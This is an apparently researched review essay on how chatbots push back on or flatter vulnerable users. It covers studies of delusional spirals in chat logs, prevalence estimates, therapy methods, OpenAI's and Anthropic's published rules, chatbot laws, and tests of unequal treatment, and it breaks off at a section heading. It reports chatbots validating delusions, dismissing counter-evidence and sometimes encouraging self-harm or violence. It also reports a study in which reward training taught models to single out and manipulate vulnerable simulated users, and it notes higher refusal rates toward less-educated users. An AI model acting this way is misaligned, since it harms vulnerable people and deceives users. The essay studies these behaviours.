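Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose false beliefs had grown over long exchanges with a chatbot. Some had answered a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came to the study through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

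The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. About half of the users discussed theories about topics such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The team wrote 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot has feelings. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted the message on a scale from 0 to 10. The team counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others. They then checked 560 messages by hand.

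Gemini flagged an average of 37.5 percent of the chatbot's messages across the 19 people as ascribing grand significance to the user or their ideas, which is probably too high. The chatbot told one user, for example, that their insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The hand-checked sample included 13 messages flagged for this code, and a majority of the human raters agreed on only four of them. If that share held throughout, the true figure would be about 12 percent, though with so few checks it could be from about 3 to 23 percent. The three raters also found the code hard to apply, and never unanimously agreed that a message fitted it.

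Gemini flagged the chatbot for dismissing counter-evidence in 2.7 percent of its messages. This figure is even less certain, because the raters confirmed no cases among the 20 messages they checked for that code. The researchers' reading of the logs is better evidence that it happened. One user who discussed AI consciousness showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that cast doubt on the idea. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. So an agreeable chatbot can also weaken pushback from a user's friends.

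None of the 28 codes covers a chatbot that challenges a delusion, so the study can't show how often that happened or how users responded. The codes do cover whether the chatbot discouraged self-harm or violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and in 56 percent of these cases the chatbot soon discouraged self-harm or pointed to sources of help. In 10 percent, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 17 percent of cases and encouraged it in 33 percent. These percentages are very rough, because when raters checked ten flagged messages for each behaviour, they confirmed seven for discouraging self-harm but only three for each of the other three behaviours.

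### How a chatbot keeps a delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 such users to estimate how much the user and the chatbot influenced each other. Their statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes further delusional messages more likely and then fades:

push after *t* turns = initial strength × ½^(*t* / half-life)

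They measured the strength of each influence in log-odds, a scale on which adding about 0.7 doubles the odds. A user's delusional message had a very strong initial influence on the chatbot (5.68), but this halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker (1.25) and lasted a little longer. Its influence on its own later messages also started at 1.25 but took two and a half turns to halve. After five turns, the user's influence on the chatbot has almost disappeared, while the chatbot's influence on itself still raises the odds of another delusional message by more than a third.

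A chatbot that has agreed that a user can see the future will therefore tend to keep agreeing. If it later objects, it contradicts its own earlier messages as well as the user's, which might make the objection less convincing. Mehta and colleagues did not test this, because they modelled only messages that endorsed delusions. They say that researchers still need to study the effect of refusals and corrections.

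The model also roughly estimates how much users differ. The chatbot's influence was about three times as strong for a user one standard deviation above the average as for a user one standard deviation below it. Nineteen people are too few to estimate this well, and the researchers did not test which characteristics made someone easier to influence. The whole analysis relies on the order of messages, so it can't rule out that something else, such as a developing illness, made both the user's and the chatbot's messages more delusional.

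### How common the harm is

Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm using only logs from people who have already come to harm. Suppose a chatbot called some users geniuses, and 19 of them developed delusions. That would be 1 percent of those users if it said this to 1,900 people, but one in a million if it said it to 19 million. The 19 logs would look the same in either case. Researchers would also need logs from unharmed users to tell whether flattery is more common in the conversations of people who come to harm.

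*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project about harm to themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only 3 of the 185 accounts mentioned a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs. Chatbots may rarely have challenged beliefs, or people reporting harm may not have thought it worth mentioning. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8 reported a psychotic disorder.

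The best-known estimate of how many vulnerable people use chatbots comes from OpenAI data cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. The data suggest that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. According to the report, there is no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. Roughly 4 in 1,000 people have a psychotic disorder in any given year, so many users of a service with hundreds of millions of users would show such signs even if it affected no one's mental health.

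The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which warns that small changes in measurement could alter it substantially. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. If 500 in every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.03 percent of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and about 300 by mistake. The measured rate would be 0.07 percent, while the true rate would be 0.05 percent.

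OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes newer safeguards but does not update the estimate. ChatGPT has since grown to about 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, the estimate would now be 630,000 people, but the rate may have changed.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports on a newer study, in which researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients. According to Lee's summary, they judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients (0.013 percent). In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified existing distorted thinking, and in three it had triggered symptoms in patients who had none before. The true number is probably higher, because chatbot use appears in the records only if somebody mentioned it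 and a clinician wrote it down.

The Vanderbilt study also suggests that people in a first episode of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61 percent of the affected patients were in their first episode. Lee gives the share as 18 percent in a comparison group of 17 patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. Those percentages correspond to 17 of 28 patients and 3 of 17, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (we calculate p ≈ 0.006). But doctors may look harder for a cause when psychosis is new, which could make them more likely to blame a chatbot. The finding also concerns chatbot use in general, so it doesn't show how people in a first episode respond to disagreement.

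### How therapists question delusions

Telling people that their delusion is false often doesn't work. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on this by the psychologists Kyle Arnold and Julia Vakhrusheva. Its title urges therapists to "resist the negation reflex". The paper is about reactance, people's tendency to defend their position harder when they feel pushed.

Going along with the delusion is no better. Moore and colleagues cite psychological models of psychosis in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people accept it without the questioning that would normally test it against reality.

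Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis offers a middle course. If a man believes he has invented faster-than-light travel, a therapist would first ask how the idea came to him and what it means to him, since he may have felt ignored for years. The therapist might then ask how sure he is, from 0 to 100, what makes him so sure and what else could explain it. They could then agree on a test, such as showing the equations to a physicist, and decide beforehand what answer would count against the idea. This makes a bad result harder to explain away. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot explained away one user's failed first test by saying that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification".

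In this approach, the patient does much of the arguing, so he can change his mind without losing face. But a 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar found that cognitive behavioural therapy had a small effect on hallucinations and delusions, reducing them by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Therapists also use "validation" in a narrower sense than much of the writing about chatbots does. It is central to dialectical behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people with severe emotional difficulties and which combines acceptance with pressure to change. A therapist validates what makes sense in a person's reaction, such as how frightening it is to feel watched, without agreeing that anyone is watching. The same distinction applies to suicidal thoughts. Moore and colleagues note that acknowledging and discussing the feelings behind them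 can help, while indulging fantasies about suicide may make things worse.

OpenAI's example of a good reply to a delusional user follows part of this advice. The user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply first acknowledges that the user is scared, then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then explains how stress can make people feel targeted and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

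That is blunter than many therapists would be with a new patient, but a therapist has weeks to build trust, while a chatbot may have only one conversation. A chatbot that only asks gentle questions could also seem to agree, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often took neutral replies as approval. Clinicians who rated replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Their ratings reflect clinical opinion, and the people who receive such replies may react differently.

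### Depression, anxiety and fear of rejection

Most people with depression or anxiety don't have delusions. For them, the more likely harm from pushback is discouragement, which might lead someone to abandon a sound plan or stop asking for help.

People with depression may give more weight to bad news than other people do. In a 2014 experiment by Christoph Korn, Tali Sharot and colleagues, people estimated their chances of various misfortunes and then learned how common each one was. Healthy people changed their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad, but people with depression did not show this bias. A depressed café owner might therefore take a chatbot's gloomy forecast more seriously than another owner would, whether or not it was right. She would not necessarily defer to the chatbot on everything, since the study by Seow and colleagues found that people with more symptoms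 of anxiety and depression were only slightly less confident in single decisions.

Disagreement can also be encouraging. Depressed people often judge themselves too harshly, and a chatbot that agreed with a user who wrote "I fail at everything" would do more harm than one that objected. But simply contradicting the user may not achieve much. In the anagram experiments by Josephs and colleagues, people with low self-esteem seemed not to trust signs of their own success. Cognitive therapists usually ask depressed patients to find evidence for and against their beliefs, much as they do with delusions.

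Reassurance is often a problem for people with anxiety. Someone who fears an illness feels better after hearing that a symptom is harmless, but the doubt soon returns and they ask again, so therapists try to help patients resist the urge to keep checking. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical argument that chatbots could strengthen this habit in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Useful pushback might mean asking why the user wants to check again, even if nothing they have said is false.

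In 1996 the psychologists Geraldine Downey and Scott Feldman described people who are especially sensitive to rejection as anxiously expecting it, readily seeing it and overreacting to it. Someone like this could hear "I think you were unfair to your friend" as "you are a bad person". They may find a chatbot easier to talk to than a person. One person interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues felt no shame with a chatbot but said of talking to real people, "I can't help but feel judgment". Users might lose that comfort if the chatbot began to criticise them.

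### What users say about validation and challenge

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who already used general chatbots for emotional support, and had eight of them keep a diary for four weeks. Participants valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged and getting help putting their feelings into words. They also worried about becoming dependent and about hearing only their own side of a story.

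Many kept using the chatbot because they had few alternatives. One had stopped therapy because of the cost and said the chatbot "helped to dissect and pick my own brain". Another could not afford online therapy even at a reduced rate. If criticism drove such a person away from the chatbot, they could lose their only support, while someone with a therapist or close friends would lose much less. The harm from the same pushback may therefore depend on what other help people have as well as on their diagnosis.

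In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found a similar mix of views in about 144,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. People dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirmation and found it supportive. The researchers conclude that developers should not try to remove agreeable behaviour altogether.

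Other users wanted more challenge from ChatGPT. One with anxiety complained that it gave them illness statistics without question and left them stuck in a spiral of worry. Another warned that ChatGPT kept telling people they were right, so they were cutting off friends who tried to help them. A third thought people who had long gone without validation were the most likely to become attached to a chatbot that offered it.

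These accounts show that people in distress don't all want the same thing, and that one person may want both comfort and challenge. They are weaker evidence about what helps, because neither study confirmed diagnoses or measured whether symptoms improved, and people can find a conversation comforting even if it prolongs a problem.

### The missing trial

None of the studies described here randomly assigned people with a mental illness to chatbots that disagree to different degrees or in different ways, so none can show whether pushback helps or harms them. Moore and colleagues describe the closest study, a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had fewer symptoms after using it than similar people on a waiting list. But because the comparison group had no chatbot, the trial can't show whether users improved because Therabot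 challenged them, comforted them or kept them company.

Part of this gap will probably remain for delusions because, as Mehta and colleagues point out, it would be unethical to provoke long delusional episodes to study them. A trial in depression would be easier to justify. Researchers could give patients already in treatment one of two versions of a therapy chatbot, both of which dispute the same self-critical thoughts. One version would contradict the thought directly, and the other would ask the patient for evidence first. If the researchers measured sensitivity to rejection beforehand, they could test whether the direct version discourages some patients more than others.

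## Developers' rules, laws and tests of how models treat vulnerable users

Even without such a trial, OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their chatbots should treat people who want praise, hold false beliefs or seem to be in crisis, and American states have begun to pass laws on the subject. Researchers have also tested whether models treat some users differently from others.

A chatbot can adapt the manner or the substance of its pushback to a person. Adapting the manner means changing the tone, order, timing or length but keeping the assessment the same, while adapting the substance means changing which disagreements or criticisms the person hears at all. For example, a chatbot adapts the manner when it praises a nervous café owner's menu before telling her that the forecast is too high. If it never mentions the forecast, it has adapted the substance.

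### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, a model may sympathise with a mistaken user, but the facts it gives must not depend on what the user believes. It also must not tell white lies. For example, if someone who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, the model should not promise that she will.

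OpenAI also treats leaving out a criticism as a failure. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects a friendly reply that never mentions the syllables and approves an equally friendly one that does.

Some of the examples do allow the substance to change:

| What the user does or reveals | What OpenAI wants the model to do | What changes |
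|---|---|---|
| Submits the same proof under a different name | Give it the same score | Nothing |
| Insists that the Earth is flat after one correction | Restate the consensus briefly and stop arguing | Manner |
| Gets frustrated and refuses to hear both sides | Present things from the user's side from then on | Substance (less pushback) |
| Wants to resign tomorrow, having said earlier that a stable income is a priority | Raise the conflict before writing the letter | Substance (more pushback) |
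| Has not slept for two nights, feels close to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland | Suggest rest and talking to someone, without looking up flights | Substance (more pushback) |

In the last two rows, the model pushes back because of what it knows about the person. If a well-rested tourist asked for the same flight, the model would presumably just find it. The frustrated user hears less disagreement, but only after demanding that the model disagree less. In these examples, the model doesn't quietly drop a valid criticism because a user seems fragile.

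The nearest thing to an exception is OpenAI's example of a user who writes that they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. The approved reply acknowledges how painful that feeling is and gives crisis numbers, but doesn't dispute the user's claim to have let everyone down. OpenAI wants the model to help such people feel heard rather than try to fix the problem. It also rejects cheerful reassurance, both here and in reply to a user who says they are bad at drawing faces.

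The examples on delusions are gentler than some of OpenAI's other advice. When a user says that newscasters can read their thoughts but doesn't seem upset, the approved reply calls this interesting and asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related, but never states that newscasters can't read minds. In the aircraft example that OpenAI published the same month, the model told a frightened user outright that no outside force can steal thoughts. The user's fear may explain the difference, but a user could mistake the gentler reply for agreement.

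OpenAI's rules limit pressure on users as well as flattery. If a model thinks a user is working against their own goals, it should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision, without becoming "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

Nobody can override the fairness rule behind the identical proofs, but the rule against sycophancy is only a default, which a user or an app's developer can switch off with an explicit instruction. A company that builds a companion on an OpenAI model therefore has more freedom to make it flatter users than to make it grade their work according to their names.

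The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI admits that they do not yet fully follow it. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well the models follow it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, the target of much everyday pushback.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

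Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on general principles than OpenAI's document, but makes a similar distinction between manner and substance. Anthropic's phrase for this is "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame bad news with compassion, but it may not mislead people, even with white lies.

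The line is less clear when Claude chooses what to emphasise. Suppose it spends four paragraphs on a café's menu and one sentence on a forecast that would bankrupt the owner. Every statement could be true, and a confident reader might still notice the sentence about the forecast, but an anxious reader hoping for good news could miss it.

Anthropic also warns against paternalism, such as moralising when nobody asked for it, and wants Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions. Users can ask for harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while helping them find other sources of support.

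Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults. If there are signs that a user is a minor, Claude should adjust its answers, but it should not guess someone's age from inconclusive evidence.

### Separate rules for teenagers

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach to uncertainty about age. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company said it would treat users as under 18 whenever it was not confident of their age, and let adults verify theirs. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026. OpenAI automatically moves people into it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its software estimates they are under 18.

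Teenagers get more refusals than adults. Under the December 2025 rules, the model should refuse requests involving dangerous activities, substance misuse, violent or sexual roleplay, or hiding unsafe behaviour, and should encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult. OpenAI also wants the model to take extra care over body image and disordered eating. To limit closeness, the August 2026 rules add that the model should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

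OpenAI's summaries of these rules include no instruction to correct teenagers' essays or opinions more gently than adults'. One of the four commitments behind the rules is to treat teenagers as teenagers, neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults. That could justify a kinder tone but doesn't obviously justify leaving out a criticism. If the limits on closeness work, they might make a chatbot's disagreement less painful, since De Freitas's evidence suggests people react worse to changes in a chatbot they are attached to.

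### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI that exploit vulnerable people. The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system exploits a person's or group's vulnerability.
- The vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
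- The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
- The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A long-term mental illness can count as a disability. Low self-esteem, inexperience and doubt about an answer are not on the list, although experiments have linked such doubt to yielding more consistently than any other characteristic. The harm must also be significant. A chatbot that tells a teenager once, with reasons, that her essay is weak is unlikely to meet the last two conditions, but a companion chatbot that begs a lonely child every night not to log off might. The ban covers flattery as well as criticism, so a chatbot that reinforced a user's delusions could fall under it if the other conditions were met.

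According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), US state legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law. The report also gives 16 as the number of states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, and both figures can be right only if each state passed one law.

JCOTS describes the recent laws as overwhelmingly concerned with emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, though some also affect disagreement indirectly. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. In practice, a companion has to object when a user proposes suicide. Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, restricts flattery more directly by requiring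 companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from manipulating minors, for example with excessive praise meant to create attachment. This rule neither requires a chatbot to correct a teenager's mistakes nor specifies how it should.

Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. A White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says this led several states to concentrate on minors. These provisions are therefore weak evidence that chatbots harm minors more than adults. JCOTS found documented harm to both groups, but only limited scientific evidence on minors. It recommends protecting all users from extreme harm, and it lists sycophancy among the design features associated with emotional risk.

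### Education, language and writing style

A model can treat users unequally even without a rule requiring it. In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested this by placing a short invented biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied in education, English fluency and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are now old, so the results don't describe current chatbots.

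All three models answered less accurately when the user seemed less educated or less fluent in English. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 percent of questions from less educated users who were not native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when the prompt included no biography. Some of the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. A wrong answer there means the model repeated a misconception instead of correcting it, so the people who might have most needed the correction were less likely to get it.

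Few users give a model their biography, but the way they write can have a similar effect. In 2025 Abinitha Gourabathina, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors or making the patient sound unsure. Across these changes, four models became 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. An anxious patient or one with limited English could miss a warning that another patient with the same symptoms would get.

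In 2024, OpenAI tested whether users' names affected its models' answers to real ChatGPT requests. It found no overall difference in answer quality between users whose names suggested different genders or ethnic groups, and harmful stereotypes explained fewer than 1 percent of the differences it did find. This doesn't contradict the work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which used biographies, because a name gives a model much less information about a user.

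### Sad users and warm models

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) tested whether making a model friendlier changes what it tells people. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer, then asked them factual and medical questions. They added personal remarks to some questions, such as a statement that the user felt down.

The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by about 7 percentage points on average. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user was sad. Models trained to sound colder did not lose accuracy in this way, so the warmth, rather than the extra training, seems to have caused the problem.

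The effect of warmth depended on the user's mood, which is an interaction. The users were invented, so no real person was misled. The result still matters for the published rules, which assume that a developer can soften a model's manner without changing the substance of its answers. In these models, training for a softer manner also changed the substance, especially for the users a developer would most want to comfort.

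### Training on users' approval

Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers. If some people rate flattery more highly, a model could learn to flatter only them. Suppose, for example, that 2 percent of users are susceptible to flattery. They approve of 90 percent of flattering answers and 60 percent of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 40 percent of flattering answers and 70 percent of honest ones. A model would then get the most approval by flattering the susceptible users and being honest with everyone else.

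| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Be honest with everyone | 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 70 = 69.8% |
| Flatter everyone | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 40 = 41.0% |
| Flatter only susceptible users | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 70 = 70.4% |

The third policy has the highest average approval by 0.6 points, so training would favour it, and a developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the change. But the policy keeps this advantage only if the model is good at recognising susceptible users. In this example, flattering one of the other users by mistake loses as much approval as flattering a susceptible user gains, and the other users outnumber the susceptible ones 49 to 1. Even if the model recognised every susceptible user, the policy would lose its advantage if it also flattered more than about 2 percent of the others.

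Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on user approval can teach a model to single out vulnerable people. They trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. One trained model advised a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. The experiment does not show that any company's chatbot does this, because companies also use other training signals and safety checks.

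A milder version of the problem reached users in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. The update seems to have flattered users in general, with no sign that it targeted susceptible ones.

### Users who describe manipulative or callous behaviour

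Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, tested how models respond to signs of the "dark triad" traits of Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy (callousness and recklessness). They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write mild, medium and severe versions of 64 scenarios, then edited the resulting 192 messages by hand. In each message, an imaginary user describes something they did and asks the model to agree that it was fine.

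GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next each replied to every message. GPT-4o labelled 90 percent of the replies as correcting the user, 5 percent as ambivalent, 4 percent as reinforcing the behaviour and 1 percent as refusals. Its labels matched the majority label from three human raters for 83 percent of a sample of replies.

Qwen corrected the user in every severe case but endorsed the behaviour in 23 percent of the mild ones. We calculate from the published percentages that these endorsements made up 15 of the experiment's 29 reinforcing replies. Claude never reinforced the behaviour, and GPT-5 seems to have done so once.

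More correction may not always be better. In one mild case, the user tells their parents honestly, without exaggerating, about a brother's risky investments and a sister's overspending. Qwen called this healthy and mature. Claude listed "red flags" in the user's wording. GPT-5 said that honesty here was natural and could help, then explained how to do it fairly. Reasonable people could prefer GPT-5's answer to Claude's, but a score that rewards correction rates them equally. Henestrosa and colleagues also found that, among the four models, caring language was least common in Claude's corrections and most common in Llama's. They did not test how either tone affects people.

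The experiment also can't show whether models treat people with dark traits differently, because the messages varied what the user had done but never described the same act by people with different personalities. A model that corrects lying would do equally well on this test whether or not it detected anything about the user's character.

### Simulated students

In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated twenty students who quarrelled, made up and sometimes took their worries to a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer in one of six styles. A second call to Gemini then determined how each conversation changed the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI.

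In all ten simulated classrooms, students were less self-reliant and more dependent on AI with a chatbot that affirmed everything than with no chatbot. A chatbot that blamed students left them more stressed and less happy, and more of them stopped attending school. A chatbot that focused on solutions made no consistent difference.

These results depend heavily on the program's rules. Without a chatbot, a student's self-reliance can rise but never fall, so almost any alternative could look worse. A student who ends a day with zero happiness leaves school permanently. Tamai and Dan say that the numbers do not measure effects on human users. They also compared whole classes, so the simulation provides little evidence about which students a blaming chatbot would hurt most.

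### Tests based on real conversations

Fewer tests use real people's conversations. Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people, then compared how models answered with and without that context. Models tended to agree with users more when they had the context. A stored summary of the user, like the "memory" in many chatbots, had the largest effect, with a reported 45 percent increase in agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

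A chatbot may therefore push back less on its most frequent users as it learns more about them. That could matter for someone who confides in it every day, but 38 people are too few to show whether the effect is stronger for those who are lonely, young or ill.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that replies from an updated GPT-5 met the company's own standards in 92 percent of test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. For suicide and self-harm, the figures were 91 and 77 percent. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the older model probably did better than 27 percent in ordinary use. An automated grader scored the replies, and the tests did not measure whether users came to less harm.

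### How well can software recognise age and distress?

Any rule that gives vulnerable users different replies depends on recognising them. JCOTS lists three ways to establish age: asking for a birth date, estimating age from behaviour, and checking a document such as a driving licence. Teenagers can lie about their birth date, and many adults don't want to upload a licence, so companies have turned to estimation. OpenAI's system uses signals such as how old an account is and what time of day its owner is active. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

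Language models can infer personal details from text alone. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 Reddit users' comments and asked it to guess details such as age, sex and location. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. But the researchers tested only details that human readers had worked out from the comments, so the figure would be lower for people who reveal little about themselves.

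A company that estimates users' ages also has to choose between missing more minors and wrongly flagging more adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18. A lenient setting might identify 80 of them and wrongly flag 5 percent of the adults, which is 45 people. A cautious setting might identify 95 and flag 20 percent of the adults, or 180 people. For each additional minor identified, nine more adults would lose the normal version. OpenAI errs on the side of caution by default, and adults can correct the mistake by proving their age.

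Distress is harder to recognise, and people have no document to show that they are well. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues used the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients to predict which of them had a diagnosis of depression in their medical records. Given one patient diagnosed with depression and one not, the software would score the diagnosed patient higher about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

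Accuracy can also differ between groups. Sunny Rai and colleagues found in 2024 that language on Facebook predicted the severity of depression in white Americans but was a poor predictor in Black Americans, even when they built the model only from Black participants' posts. Today's chatbots are much more capable than that software and receive more personal messages, so they may do better. If they don't, a chatbot that softens its replies for depressed users would miss a larger share of depressed Black users than of depressed white users.

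Chatbots usually do best when people state their problem plainly. They can easily identify a user who writes that they want to die, but are likely to miss someone who asks an ordinary question about a flight without mentioning that they haven't slept for two nights. In the tests of dark traits, Qwen similarly handled every severe case well and made most of its mistakes in the mild ones. Rules that depend on signs of vulnerability will therefore tend to protect people who disclose a lot and miss those who are too ashamed to say how they feel or don't realise they are ill.

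## Whether a model should adapt its pushback to the user

Even if software could recognise fragile users reliably, developers would still have to decide what a chatbot should do differently for them. There are four main positions. This is what each would mean for an anxious café owner whose sales forecast is far too high:

| Position | What she hears about the forecast |
|---|---|
| The same pushback for everyone | That it is far too high, in the words any other owner would get |
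| The same assessment in a different manner | That it is far too high, in a gentler reply that starts with what works in her plan |
| Less or no pushback for fragile users | A faint doubt, or nothing |
| Adaptation only on request | The standard reply, unless she has asked for a gentler or harsher one |

### The same pushback for everyone

Two people who submit the same plan should get the same criticism, because the plan has the same problem and both are equally entitled to hear about it. A chatbot that goes easier on one of them treats her as less able to take criticism than other people without asking her, which most adults would resent in a colleague. Outsiders can easily check whether a chatbot follows this rule by submitting one plan from two accounts and comparing the replies. OpenAI applies the rule to marking, where the same proof must get the same score under any name.

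But the same words don't always show the same respect. *Understanding Civility* describes politeness as a way of showing respect to people one has to live with, and *Civility as Politeness During COVID-19* points out that politeness can fail to convey that respect. Some cultures prefer directness and others a more roundabout approach, so a remark that seems refreshingly frank to one user may insult another.

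There is also a duty not to cause foreseeable hurt. English courts have faced a similar problem with stress at work. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal sided with one employer because the job's demands were ordinary and the employer did not know that the employee's doctor had advised him to change jobs. According to CMS's *Important case for Employers involved in Workplace Stress Related Claims*, an employer can usually assume that staff can cope with normal pressures "unless he knows of some particular problem or vulnerability".

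By that standard, a chatbot does nothing wrong when it criticises a stranger's forecast in ordinary terms. It has reason to take more care if she has mentioned that she left hospital last week after a breakdown. This is only an analogy, since the case concerned employers' liability, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a manager.

A defender of equal treatment can reply that the chatbot should word its disagreement kindly for everybody. If kinder wording hurts fewer people and informs them just as well, there is no reason to reserve it for users who seem fragile.

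### The same assessment in a different manner

OpenAI and Anthropic both come close to this position. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may pick up the right tone from the conversation, but its standards of truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes" and should change only on an explicit instruction.

Good teachers and doctors tell a nervous person the same thing they would tell a confident one, but take longer over it. If a model does this, the café owner still gets the information she needs, that her forecast is wrong, and the extra care addresses the worry that disagreement will foreseeably hurt her.

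Manner and substance are hard to separate. *Stress as Offense to Self* discusses feedback that could offend people even when the speaker is friendly. One kind is "overkill", in which the speaker dwells on a minor mistake and keeps adding reasons why it was a mistake. A chatbot could do the same by cheerfully giving six reasons why a misspelt dish on a menu matters. To fix that, it would have to leave out some of the criticism, which changes the substance.

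The best reply is to define the assessment more narrowly, as the conclusion and any reason that might change the user's decision. A chatbot could always keep these and leave out trivial faults for everyone. For example, it could omit the misspelt dish but not the forecast. This still assumes that models can soften a reply without changing its conclusion and that readers will notice the conclusion in the softened version. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

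### Less pushback for users judged fragile

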